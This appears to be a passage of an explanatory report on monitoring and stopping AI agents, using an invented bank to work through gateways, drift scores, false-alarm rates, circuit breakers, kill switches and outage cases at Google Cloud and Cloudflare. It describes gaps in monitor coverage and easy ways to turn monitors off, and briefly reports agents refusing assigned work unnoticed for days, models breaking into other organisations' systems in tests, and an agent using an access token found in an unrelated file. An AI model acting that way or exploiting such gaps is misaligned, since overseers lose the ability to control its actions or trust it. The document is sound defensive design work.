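The agent has to wait for the gateway before every action, so a slow check slows all its work. The bank's million actions a day arrive 86 milliseconds apart on average. A gateway that handled one request at a time and took 100 milliseconds for each would get through only 864,000 a day, so a queue would build up. Two gateways running in parallel could keep up, but they would have to share their running totals without delay.

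Kaptein and colleagues expect even a hundred or so policies to add little to the language model's running time, since most policies compare a few stored values. They have not measured this, so a firm should time its own gateway under heavy load. EU trading firms must test their systems and controls every year with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. An equivalent test for the bank would use twice as many requests as it received on its busiest day.

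The bank must also decide what happens when the gateway breaks. Failing closed for ten minutes would delay 2,000 payments worth £1 million, while failing open would let them through unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees, and advise having a backup. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that, with this default, a fault in the checking software stops every agent. For payments, a stoppage is usually less harmful than skipping the checks, because a supplier can wait ten minutes. Agents that only file invoices could reasonably carry on unchecked, since staff can correct their errors later.

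### What rules miss

Rules work poorly when harm depends on meaning. Suppose a genuine supplier bills the bank £4,000 for repairs it never made. The payment matches the invoice, the account is on the approved list and the amount is below every cap, so the gateway allows it. The bank could add a rule that requires a signed job sheet, but the supplier could forge one. Emails are harder still, because a rule can restrict who receives them but cannot reliably recognise a sentence that commits the bank to a price it never agreed to. An AI overseer could read the text, though it would also make errors.

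Rules can also miss harm caused by many individually permitted decisions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 automated credit-scoring components that judged two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group had short credit histories, which made their creditworthiness harder to estimate. Every component lowered an applicant's score in proportion to that uncertainty, so it reduced that group's scores more. Every component still passed every check, because the checks only tested whether it treated applicants with the same final score alike.

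In the simulation, the uncertainty in applicants' estimated scores was 0.30 for the group with long histories and 0.65 for the other group. If one applicant from each group has an estimated score of 0.60, and a component subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty, their scores fall to 0.51 and 0.405. The pass mark is 0.45, so only the applicant with the long history gets a loan. The components became more cautious over time because they all responded to the same signal about loan losses, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

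The researchers built the simulation to demonstrate this mechanism, and it does not show how often real lenders have the problem. They also tested a control that measured the gap itself and reduced some components' authority whenever the gap exceeded 5 points. This kept the gap at 5.2 points, but the control had exact figures and acted without delay, and a real one would have neither advantage. A check on a single application cannot limit the gap, because the gap appears only across many decisions, so the lender has to measure it while the system runs.

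## Monitoring actions as they happen

Some faults show up only across many actions, like the gap in approval rates that grew in Santander's simulation. Continuous monitoring looks for such faults while the agents work. Software records each action, compares recent actions with normal behaviour, and responds when the difference becomes too large.

### What to record

At the invented bank, the gateway should write the record of each payment, not the agent. For one £620 payment, the record might include the invoice and emails that the agent read, its tool calls in order, the gateway's decision, and whether the payment went through. It should also include the agent's identity, its model version and the limits then in force. Without the model version, staff who notice odd payments on Tuesday may not realise that a new model went live on Monday.

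In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) also propose that the monitor record what was later found to have caused a problem, with the evidence for it. It would treat a suspected cause as provisional until an audit or experiment supports it, so that the monitor doesn't learn from its own guesses.

The bank has to decide what happens if logging fails. RiskGate, the software Marín and Chaudhary built to demonstrate their method, lets agents keep working. This avoids a stoppage, but staff have no record of a period when something was broken. For payments, it would be safer to pause the agents once the log has been down for about a minute.

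### Scoring unusual behaviour

An agent's behaviour can drift, meaning it changes without anyone editing the code, perhaps because the incoming invoices are different. Marín and Chaudhary cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions and cut the agents' success rate by 42%.

To measure drift, a monitor needs a model of normal behaviour. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's examples, an agent has made 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 changes to accounts. They add one to each count, so that an action the agent has never taken doesn't look impossible, and divide by the total. The normal shares are then 68.9%, 20.4% and 10.7%. RiskGate compares these with the shares in the agent's last 200 tool calls:

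drift = sum over all kinds of action of p × log₂(p ÷ q)

Here q is the normal share of one kind of action and p is its recent share. The result is in bits, and is zero if nothing has changed. The drift is about 0.04 bits if transfers rise to 30% and balance checks fall to 60%, and about 0.15 bits if transfers rise to 40% and balance checks fall to 50%. The limit in the example is 0.085 bits, so RiskGate would start blocking when transfers reached about 35%.

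RiskGate sets its limits by simulating 5,000 windows of normal behaviour and choosing a value that only 0.5% of them exceed. It does this separately for tool calls and transaction outcomes, so false alarms should occur at most 1% of the time. That could still be 14 minutes a day for each agent. If the bank ran 100 agents, RiskGate might be wrongly blocking one of them at any moment. False alarms would probably be more common than this, because the simulation ignores that real actions come in runs, such as a batch of month-end payments.

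This measure counts kinds of action and ignores their details. If a fault sends every payment to the wrong account, the agent still makes the same mix of balance checks and transfers, so the drift score stays at zero. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their software's drift measure does not track amounts or destinations. They suggest also tracking response times, costs and error codes. Error codes would reveal some unusual tool use. For example, an agent that normally gets two refusals a day from the gateway and then gets 50 in an hour is attempting things outside its job.

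RiskGate has separate rules for four suspicious sequences: several transfers to one destination that are each below an approval threshold but together exceed it, a change of login details followed by a transfer, steadily rising amounts to one destination, and money that returns to where it started. Marín and Chaudhary's five transfers of $4,800 fit the first pattern, because the threshold is $5,000. After four transfers, $19,200 has gone and the drift score is only 0.002 bits. The sequence rule then blocks the fifth transfer. The rule's conditions are already met at the third, so a bank that used the rule should check that it acts that early.

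### From a score to a response

A score protects people only if the firm ties it to a response, and the right response depends partly on how much disruption a false alarm would cause. Holding one payment for three minutes causes almost no disruption, so the bank can do that on weak evidence. Cutting an agent's payment cap from £10,000 to £500 delays some of its work, and stopping every agent holds up £100,000 of payments a minute. The bank might therefore hold a single odd payment and alert a reviewer, tighten an agent's limits after several odd payments, and stop all the agents if many of them go wrong in the same way.

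RiskGate automates the later steps. It combines its measures into a health score between −1 and +1, and tightens its thresholds if the score falls below 0.3 or any measure crosses its limit. If it cannot tighten them further, it stops the agent. This part of the software can never loosen a threshold, so an attacker cannot trick it into doing so.

The drawback is that the effects of false alarms add up. If one false alarm a day cut an agent's permitted speed by a tenth, the agent would be running at less than half speed after a week unless someone reset the limit.

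A combined score can also hide a single failing measure. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of an agent that pre-approves loans and gradually blocks more applicants from one group than from others. After 300 applications, the fairness measure is forecast to cross its limit in another 181. But the combined score gives a forecast of 1,219, because the other two measures are healthy and keep the average up. A firm should therefore forecast each measure separately.

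### The five-second rule for trading alerts

A European Commission regulation requires firms to monitor all algorithmic trading in real time, including their clients' orders, for signs of disorder. Its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires the monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, and the British version still set a five-second limit in February 2026. Trading venues such as stock exchanges have the same limit under the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, and must monitor their members' orders individually and in total.

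The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but has no fixed deadline. At the invented bank, misdirected payments would cost about £8,300 in five seconds, and another £300,000 if a reviewer then took three minutes to decide what to do.

The rule is also unclear about when to start timing if the problem is a change in an agent's overall behaviour. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, and a fault suddenly raises the share that are transfers from 20% to 40%. The drift score is based on the last 200 calls, nearly all of which are at first from before the fault, so it takes about 150 new calls, or seven and a half minutes, to reach 0.085 bits. An alert five seconds later would be prompt if timed from when the score reached that level, but very late if timed from the fault.

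### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 of the bank's million daily actions are harmful, and its monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions but also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are for harmful actions.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = h(1 − m) ÷ [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

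Here h is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When harm is this rare, reducing the miss rate barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even if the monitor missed nothing, only 2% of its alerts would be real. To make half of them real, the bank would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions.

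At three minutes per alert, the bank needs about 32 full-time reviewers. Each would look at 160 alerts in an eight-hour shift and find only about three real ones, so they would struggle to stay attentive. The bank could instead add a second stage, such as a slower and more expensive AI overseer that examines only the flagged actions. Suppose this stage dismisses nine tenths of the false alarms but also a tenth of the real ones.

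| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught each day | 90 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| False alarms each day | About 5,000 | About 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 14% |
| Review time each day | 255 hours | 29 hours |
| Full-time reviewers | About 32 | About 4 |

These figures assume that the two stages make independent errors. If the second stage misjudges the same harmless payments as the monitor, it will remove fewer false alarms. If it removed only half, the bank would need about 16 reviewers. The second stage also cannot catch the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed, because it never receives them.

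The value of the second stage depends on how much harm each missed action does. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, the second stage saves about £6,800 a day in review time, ignoring the cost of running it, but it lets nine more harmful actions through. The bank gains if those actions cost it less than about £750 each, as a typical £500 payment would. If they cost more, employing the 32 reviewers is cheaper.

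The bank can also reduce false alarms by concentrating its monitor on the actions most likely to be harmful. Suppose 20,000 of the daily actions are first payments to new accounts, and these include 60 of the 100 harmful actions. A monitor with the same error rates would catch 54 of the 60 and raise only about 100 false alarms, so more than a third of its alerts would be real. The bank would still need to check the remaining actions for the other 40 harmful ones, but it could use a check that costs less to run. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommends ongoing monitoring in proportion to the importance and risk of each use of AI.

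### Two proposals for estimating hidden risk

Marín and Chaudhary's measures of drift and suspicious sequences are part of a more general rule. They would allow an action only if:

S ≥ B + ε

S is the agent's observed capacity, estimated from how well the action fits the agent's normal record. B is an estimated upper bound on the risk that isn't visible from the action alone. It is the sum of drift, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm that appears only in a sequence of actions. The last term, ε, is a safety margin.

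Say a payment has an S of 0.9, the three parts of B are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the margin is 0.2. B plus the margin is 0.8, which is less than S, so the payment goes ahead. If the drift part rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the total becomes 1.0 and the rule blocks the payment.

RiskGate compares its measures with separate limits instead of computing this sum, and a single check can block an action regardless of the other results. That is probably wise, since one measure is in bits and another is a difference between percentages, so it isn't clear what their total would mean. Marín and Chaudhary themselves describe the rule as a design principle.

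The RiskGate paper compares its design with 11 failures that Shapira and colleagues recorded over two weeks of trying to make agents misbehave, including a loop that ran for nine days. By the paper's own assessment, RiskGate would cover two of these failures well, eight partly and one poorly. The one it would cover poorly involved agents working together, whereas RiskGate monitors each agent separately. The paper gives no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

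One of their settings seems to work against their stated preference for overestimating risk rather than underestimating it. The part of RiskGate that learns where to set the drift thresholds loses two points for a false alarm and only one for a missed problem. It gains 1.5 points for a correct alarm and 0.5 for correctly allowing an action. With these numbers, raising an alarm is worthwhile only if the action is more likely than not to be harmful. At the bank, a three-minute check costs £1.50 and a bad payment costs £500, so a check is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.3%.

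Banerjee and Raju's proposal, CENTRY, keeps a running estimate of the risk from three parts of an AI system: its data, its hardware and its models. It treats the system as a black box and repeatedly predicts what it will do next, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, estimates which of the three parts might explain it, and updates its own model. If the estimated risk from one part is too high, CENTRY changes that part, for example by cutting off a source of data or switching to a safer model. The change affects only later behaviour, so CENTRY cannot stop a bad payment that has already gone out.

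The measure of surprise is −ln(p), where p is the probability CENTRY assigned to the behaviour. Banerjee and Raju illustrate it with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant is usually cautious, and CENTRY assigns a probability of 4% to a confident answer with no sources. When the assistant gives such an answer, the surprise is 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5.

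CENTRY then puts the probability of raised risk at 98% for the data, 4% for the model and 1% for the hardware. Because the figure for the data is above 90%, CENTRY cuts off an unreliable source of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the probability for the data will then fall to 2%. Banerjee and Raju made up all these numbers to show how the method works, and they have not tested it on a real system.

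Surprising behaviour may be harmless, and some harmful behaviour may not be surprising, so CENTRY uses surprise only to prompt further investigation and bases its interventions on the estimated risks. Even so, the threshold in the example would be far too low for the bank, which would have 40,000 actions a day to investigate if 4% of normal actions were that surprising.

### Can anyone calibrate these estimates?

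Risk estimates are calibrated if events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. CENTRY's main safety guarantee depends on calibration. The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, all three risks will stay within their limits for a chosen period, provided that the estimates are accurate enough and the interventions keep those estimates low enough.

This is hard to check. Suppose the bank wants a 95% chance that all three risks stay within their limits for ten steps. That makes 30 ways to fail, so if the bank divides the permitted 5% equally among them, each can have a probability of at most 0.17%. To be 95% confident that a probability is that low, the bank would need about 1,800 comparable steps without a single failure. It would also need to recognise failures without being able to observe the three risks directly.

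Banerjee and Raju suggest deliberately degrading one part of the system, such as its data, and checking that the estimate for that part rises while the others stay about the same. This is a sensible test of whether CENTRY identifies the right part, but it doesn't show that a stated risk of 2% is accurate. Their limit on the average time to detect a lasting change is also weak, because it assumes that the monitor has the size of the change as soon as the change starts, which is part of what a real monitor has to work out.

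The labelled records that Kaptein and colleagues found lacking are also slow to build. Marín and Chaudhary point out that a fraud investigation may take months to establish whether an action was harmful. The bank would learn little from checking a random sample of the actions its monitor allowed. Only ten of the nearly one million actions allowed each day are harmful, so checking 1,000 of them a day would uncover a harmful one about every hundred days.

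A faster method is to plant harmful requests in the stream, with a safeguard that stops any money from leaving. If the monitor catches 180 out of 200, its miss rate is about 10%, give or take four percentage points. But the rate may be much higher for kinds of harmful request that staff didn't think to plant.

The bank can therefore probably calibrate its scores for common faults, such as duplicate payments, because it sees them often enough to count. A score for a rare fault can still help reviewers decide which alerts to look at first, but they should not treat it as a probability.

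### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic has published several accounts of how it monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. Its latest risk report is dated 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Much of this monitoring is offline, meaning a model reads the records after the agent has acted. An earlier Anthropic risk report treats offline monitoring separately from controls that block actions.

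Monitoring coverage is partial. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the report, a monitor that reads both inputs and outputs checks roughly half of the text that agents process. It does not cover all agent use, and there are simple ways to turn it off. Outside the categories that Anthropic samples more heavily, the model Claude Opus 4.8 reads only 0.02% of traffic, and does so inconsistently. At that rate, a fault would have to occur about 3,500 times before the model had an even chance of reading one example. This may be enough to find a common fault, but it will almost certainly miss a single serious act.

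Like the bank in the example above, Anthropic uses a second stage to filter out false alarms. This leaves about 50 records of agents' work a week for its researchers to read. That is a manageable number, but the filter has to be reliable, because the researchers won't normally see a real problem that it discards.

Delays are less well documented. The investment platform Webull reported one case in which Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. A refusal may do little harm in itself, but three days is a long time for operators not to know that an agent has stopped following instructions.

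*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) also describes a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

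A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Those filters screened chats rather than agents' actions, but the bank's monitor could fail in the same way. A monitor that is switched off raises no alerts, so people may assume there are no problems. The bank can detect this by counting alerts. Its monitor normally raises about 35 every ten minutes, so if ten minutes pass without one, the monitor has almost certainly failed.

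## Stopping a system automatically, and recovering from a wrong stop

When a monitor finds a fault, firms mostly stop the agents with a kill switch or a circuit breaker. A kill switch turns off all or part of a system until someone turns it back on. A circuit breaker trips by itself when a measurement crosses a threshold, and many also reset themselves after a set time. The invented bank needs both, because software reacts faster than staff to faults its designers foresaw, but staff may spot a fault that nobody foresaw.

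Both kinds should act through the gateway, which can refuse the agent's requests and withdraw its credentials, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its obeying. The stop also has to cover any worker agents and scheduled jobs the agent has started.

### Choosing the trigger

A breaker should trip quickly when there is a fault and almost never when there isn't. Suppose the bank's monitor flags 0.5% of harmless payments. At 200 payments a minute, that is one false alarm a minute on average. If the false alarms are independent, five or more will fall in the same minute about five times a day, and ten or more about once in 17 years.

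Suppose a fault sends every payment to the wrong account and the monitor flags 90% of them. A breaker set to trip at five flags in a minute stops the agents after about six bad payments, and one set to trip at ten stops them after about 11. The higher threshold costs the bank about £2,500 more per fault but prevents five false stops a day.

In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters, for example when a large supplier changes its invoice format. The bank should therefore run the breaker for a few weeks without letting it stop anything, and count how often it would have tripped.

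The same breaker is slow to catch a small fault. If one payment in 100 goes astray, the bank loses £1,000 a minute, but flags rise only from one a minute to about 2.8, and the breaker might not trip for most of a day. A second breaker, set to trip at 100 flags in the most recent hour, would catch this fault in about 22 minutes, after the bank had lost about £22,000.

### How much to stop, and who restarts it

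The least disruptive stop is the narrowest one that contains the fault. If the bank runs 100 agents, halting one delays two payments a minute and halting all of them delays 200. But a narrow stop does little if the fault is in something the agents share, such as a new model version. Ten flagged payments suggest a problem with one agent if they all came from it, or with something shared if each came from a different agent.

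| Sign of trouble at the invented bank | What stops | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|
| Another bank's system stops responding | Payments to that bank | Software, once a test payment goes through |
| One agent keeps trying to get round the gateway | That agent, its workers and its credentials | The security team |
| The monitor flags ten payments from different agents in a minute | All payments, while agents go on reading invoices and drafting payments | Two managers, once staff have found the cause |
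| The log stops recording | All payments | Software, once the log works again |

Software can safely restart a system if the cause is likely to go away by itself. If another bank's system goes down, it will probably come back online, so the gateway can try one payment a minute and resume normal service when one succeeds. But a wrong account number in a shared record stays wrong until someone corrects it. If software restarted the agents every five minutes, they would make another 11 bad payments each time before the breaker tripped, or about £66,000 an hour.

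Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create a new fault. Say an agent sends a payment but is stopped before it marks the invoice as paid. After the restart, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. The bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number that the payment system accepts only once. For tasks with several steps, the software should also record which steps are complete, so that someone can finish the remaining steps or reverse the completed ones.

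### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known case of an automatic pause helping. American share prices fell steeply that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

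At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume. So the program sold faster, even though few traders wanted to buy the contracts and keep them.

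At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The software does this when a chain of automatic sell orders could push the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits this with starting the recovery. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told a Senate committee that trading resumed at 1,056.75 points and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4%.

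CME's explanation is plausible, although CME has an interest in praising its own software and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. The price had fallen largely because buyers had withdrawn, so giving them a few seconds to return addressed the cause. The regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee warned five seconds might not be enough after big news, when traders have to work out what prices should be.

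The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny a share.

### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic halts for individual securities. The system, called limit up-limit down, sets a band around each security's recent price. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange halts trading in that security for five minutes.

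The system had its hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy led to heavy selling. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by the regulator's staff, counted 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. The other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities. Four fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts.

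Many of the halted funds were halted more than once. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Its breakdown by trading volume shows that 90 of them had halts, although the covering memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number that had none. Of those 90 funds, 16 were halted once and 50 were halted more than four times, including one that was halted 11 times.

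Halts can spread disorder because traders price a fund by the shares it holds. If those shares are not trading, nobody can be sure what the fund is worth, so traders offer worse prices or none. The fund's price then jumps about and sets off another halt. The New York Stock Exchange was also slow to open that morning. By 9:35, five minutes after the normal start, it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there.

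Three large funds that follow the S&P 500 show the difference. Two had no halts, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times wider than normal. The third, the iShares fund, had two halts, and between them the gap grew to more than 250 times normal.

This comparison doesn't prove that the halts caused the trouble, because a fund must already be in difficulty to trigger one. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy) attributes the halts to a surge in trading and a withdrawal by the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Some halts nevertheless got in the way of a recovery. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that 60% of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows.

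Several weaknesses in the halts' design seem to have made things worse:

- **Bad starting prices.** If a security did not trade in the opening auction, the system set its band around the midpoint between the first offers to buy and sell, which was often far from a sensible price. The SEC records that most of the halts were in such securities. The exchanges changed this rule in July 2016.
- **Short halts.** A fund trader quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought that five minutes was sometimes too little for prices to settle, so that some securities resumed and soon stopped again.
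- **Disorderly restarts.** Trading could resume before the exchanges had published new bands. Markets Media describes a later amendment that prevents this and should reduce repeat halts.
- **Different rules.** Compliance Week (2016) reports that inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded made the day's problems worse.

The market-wide circuit breaker, which pauses all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, did not trip. The largest fund that follows the index fell by 7.8%, but the published index fell by only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the main findings of the SEC's note, explains that the index used Friday's closing prices, by then three days old, for shares that had not yet opened in New York.

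The invented bank's breakers could fail in the same way. If a breaker counts flagged payments and the monitor's feed freezes, the count stays at its last value however many payments go wrong. The breaker should therefore check the age of its data and treat anything more than a few seconds old as a fault.

### Two protective systems that caused outages

If every action has to pass through a control, a failure in that control can stop them all. This happened at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025 and at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025.

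Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. Its Service Control program checks that each request from a customer's software has permission and is within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It installed the code region by region, which is normally a good precaution, but the code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. The rollout therefore didn't test the code. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again.

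Google had built a kill switch, which it calls a "red button", for the new check. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The bad policy had reached every region within seconds, but the red button was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the start and did not reach every region until about 40 minutes after the start.

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot, and website owners can block visitors based on the score. The model needs a file listing the features it uses. Cloudflare's systems rebuild this file every five minutes so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

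On 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The change caused the program that builds the file to list many features twice. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. Visitors to the websites got error pages.

An automated test detected the problem within about three minutes of the first errors, but staff took nearly three hours more to stop the bad files. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down too. They restored an older file at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and all services were back to normal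 at 17:06.

At both companies, almost all the traffic that the controls blocked was legitimate. Neither had suffered an attack or a sudden increase in harmful requests.

### Failing open, failing closed and failing stale

A control fails open if it lets every action through when it breaks, and fails closed if it blocks every action. Google and Cloudflare responded to their outages by making more of their controls fail open. Google promised to separate the parts of Service Control so that requests can still go through if one check fails.

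Letting requests through when a check fails suits a quota check, since a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does little harm. It would be a poor choice for an identity check. During Cloudflare's November outage, its login service, Access, also failed, and new users who tried to log in to the applications behind it got an error page. This was inconvenient, but letting everyone in without a login would have been much worse.

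Failing open can also block people if other rules depend on the control's result. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer version crashed, while the older one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked visitors with low scores then turned away many real people. Designers therefore need to consider how the rest of the system will use a control's default answer.

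A third option is to fail stale, which means continuing with the last settings that worked. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that its systems do this where they can. If no working version is available, they fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced protection or a stoppage would be worse for the service. Under this approach, the oversized file would have left Cloudflare with a bot model a few minutes out of date.

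When a new set of payment rules is unreadable, the invented bank can also fail stale by using yesterday's rules, but not if the gateway itself has crashed. Suppose the gateway normally blocks 20 bad payments a day, worth £10,000 in total, or about £7 a minute. If a stoppage costs the bank £10 a minute in late fees and complaints, failing open looks slightly cheaper.

But that sum uses the harm on an average day, and the gateway may break on a worse one. One bad update could affect both the gateway and the agents, and the bank would then lose £100,000 a minute. An attacker who knows that the gateway fails open also has a reason to crash it. If the gateway fails closed, an attacker can still crash it to stop the bank's payments, but the bank can make those payments later.

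### Updating a control safely

Both outages began with a change to data or settings, not software. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and could reverse a bad release automatically. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that it had not done the same for settings, which reached the whole network within seconds.

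Cloudflare has since built a tool that releases changes to settings in stages, watches for errors and reverses a change if they appear. The same approach would limit the harm from a faulty gateway rule at the invented bank. If the bank first applied each new rule to one agent in 100 for ten minutes, a rule that wrongly blocked every payment would delay 20 payments instead of 2,000.

Google's outage shows that releasing a change in stages isn't enough if nothing tests the change at each stage. The bank should send test payments through the new rule, including one it should allow, one it should block and one with missing details. It should also try an empty file and one that is far too large. After the outage, Google promised to give every change to its critical programs a setting that keeps it off by default, so that engineers can turn it on gradually.

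Some updates are urgent. Cloudflare needs to react quickly to attackers, and a bank that discovers a fraud wants to block the fraudster's account immediately. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary. A bank could make an exception for a few simple changes, such as adding one account to a blocklist, and release everything else in stages.

A kill switch is an exception, since a gradual stop is of little use. But a kill switch can cause an outage too. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, Cloudflare was changing its software to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so staff followed the standard procedure and turned off the tool's rules with a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) explains that nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that starts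 another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code expected a result from it and failed when there was none.

The error had been in the code for years. The outage it caused lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), an engineer's commentary, describes it as a case of a company "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". The bank should therefore test its kill switch on every kind of agent and every kind of rule, first on a test copy and then on a small part of the live system. A switch that staff have used ten times on payment agents may still fail on agents that write emails.

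### Getting past a broken control

Staff also need a way to bypass a control that has failed. At 13:05 on 18 November, Cloudflare's engineers made two important services bypass the broken software, and errors fell well before anyone had repaired the cause. But Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, and in both outages those products kept some staff from the tools they needed. Many customers also could not log in to the dashboard to change their settings, because logging in required a check that was out of action.

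Cloudflare calls this a circular dependency, because the company needed the system working in order to repair it. Google had one too. The outage also took down its status page, so it posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud.

Engineers often call an emergency route a "break glass" procedure, after the glass over a fire alarm. Cloudflare used to limit these routes to a few people. It has now set up backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

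An emergency route is also a weak point, since it exists to get past a control. The invented bank could allow one under strict conditions:

- Two people have to open it, with credentials that do not depend on the gateway.
- It closes by itself after 30 minutes.
- It carries only payments of up to £1,000 to suppliers that the bank has paid before.
- It keeps its own log.
- No agent can reach the credentials.

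The last condition matters because PocketOS's agent found its access token in an unrelated file. The bank would use the route for payments that cannot wait, such as a refund to a customer who has no money for food, and leave the rest in the queue.

### Restarting and undoing

A restart can overload a system that has only just recovered. When Google turned off the faulty check, copies of Service Control in its larger regions restarted together and overloaded the database they all queried. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Cloudflare's dashboard failed a second time after the main repair, as a backlog of customers repeatedly tried to log in.

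Google plans to prevent this with randomised exponential backoff. Each program waits a random time before trying again, and the range of possible waits doubles after every failure. A thousand programs might spread their first attempts over one second, the next over two seconds and the next over four, so the database gets fewer requests per second.

The bank's own limits can also interrupt recovery. A ten-minute stop leaves 2,000 payments waiting, worth £1 million. If the agents send them all at once, they exceed the cap of £150,000 in any 60 seconds, which stops all payments again. If they send 280 payments a minute instead of the usual 200, they stay below the cap at £140,000 and clear the backlog in 25 minutes. Raising the cap would be quicker, but it would weaken the bank's protection when a fault is most likely to return.

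Before the restart, staff have to deal with whatever the agents did wrong. They can cancel payments that are still in the queue and correct the bank's own records from the log. They can ask other banks to return money that has already gone, though the recipient may have spent it. They can't undo an email, but they can send a correction. It helps to write down how to reverse each kind of action before any agent may perform it, because staff then find out in advance which actions can't be reversed.

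It also helps to agree on the rules for reversal in advance. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. They chose that figure after the event, and someone who had sold shares at 60% below the earlier price got them back, while someone who had sold at 59% below had to accept the loss. CME Group later called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling clearly mistaken trades. The bank could likewise agree with the banks it pays most often on how quickly each will freeze a mistaken payment.

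### Stopping many firms at once

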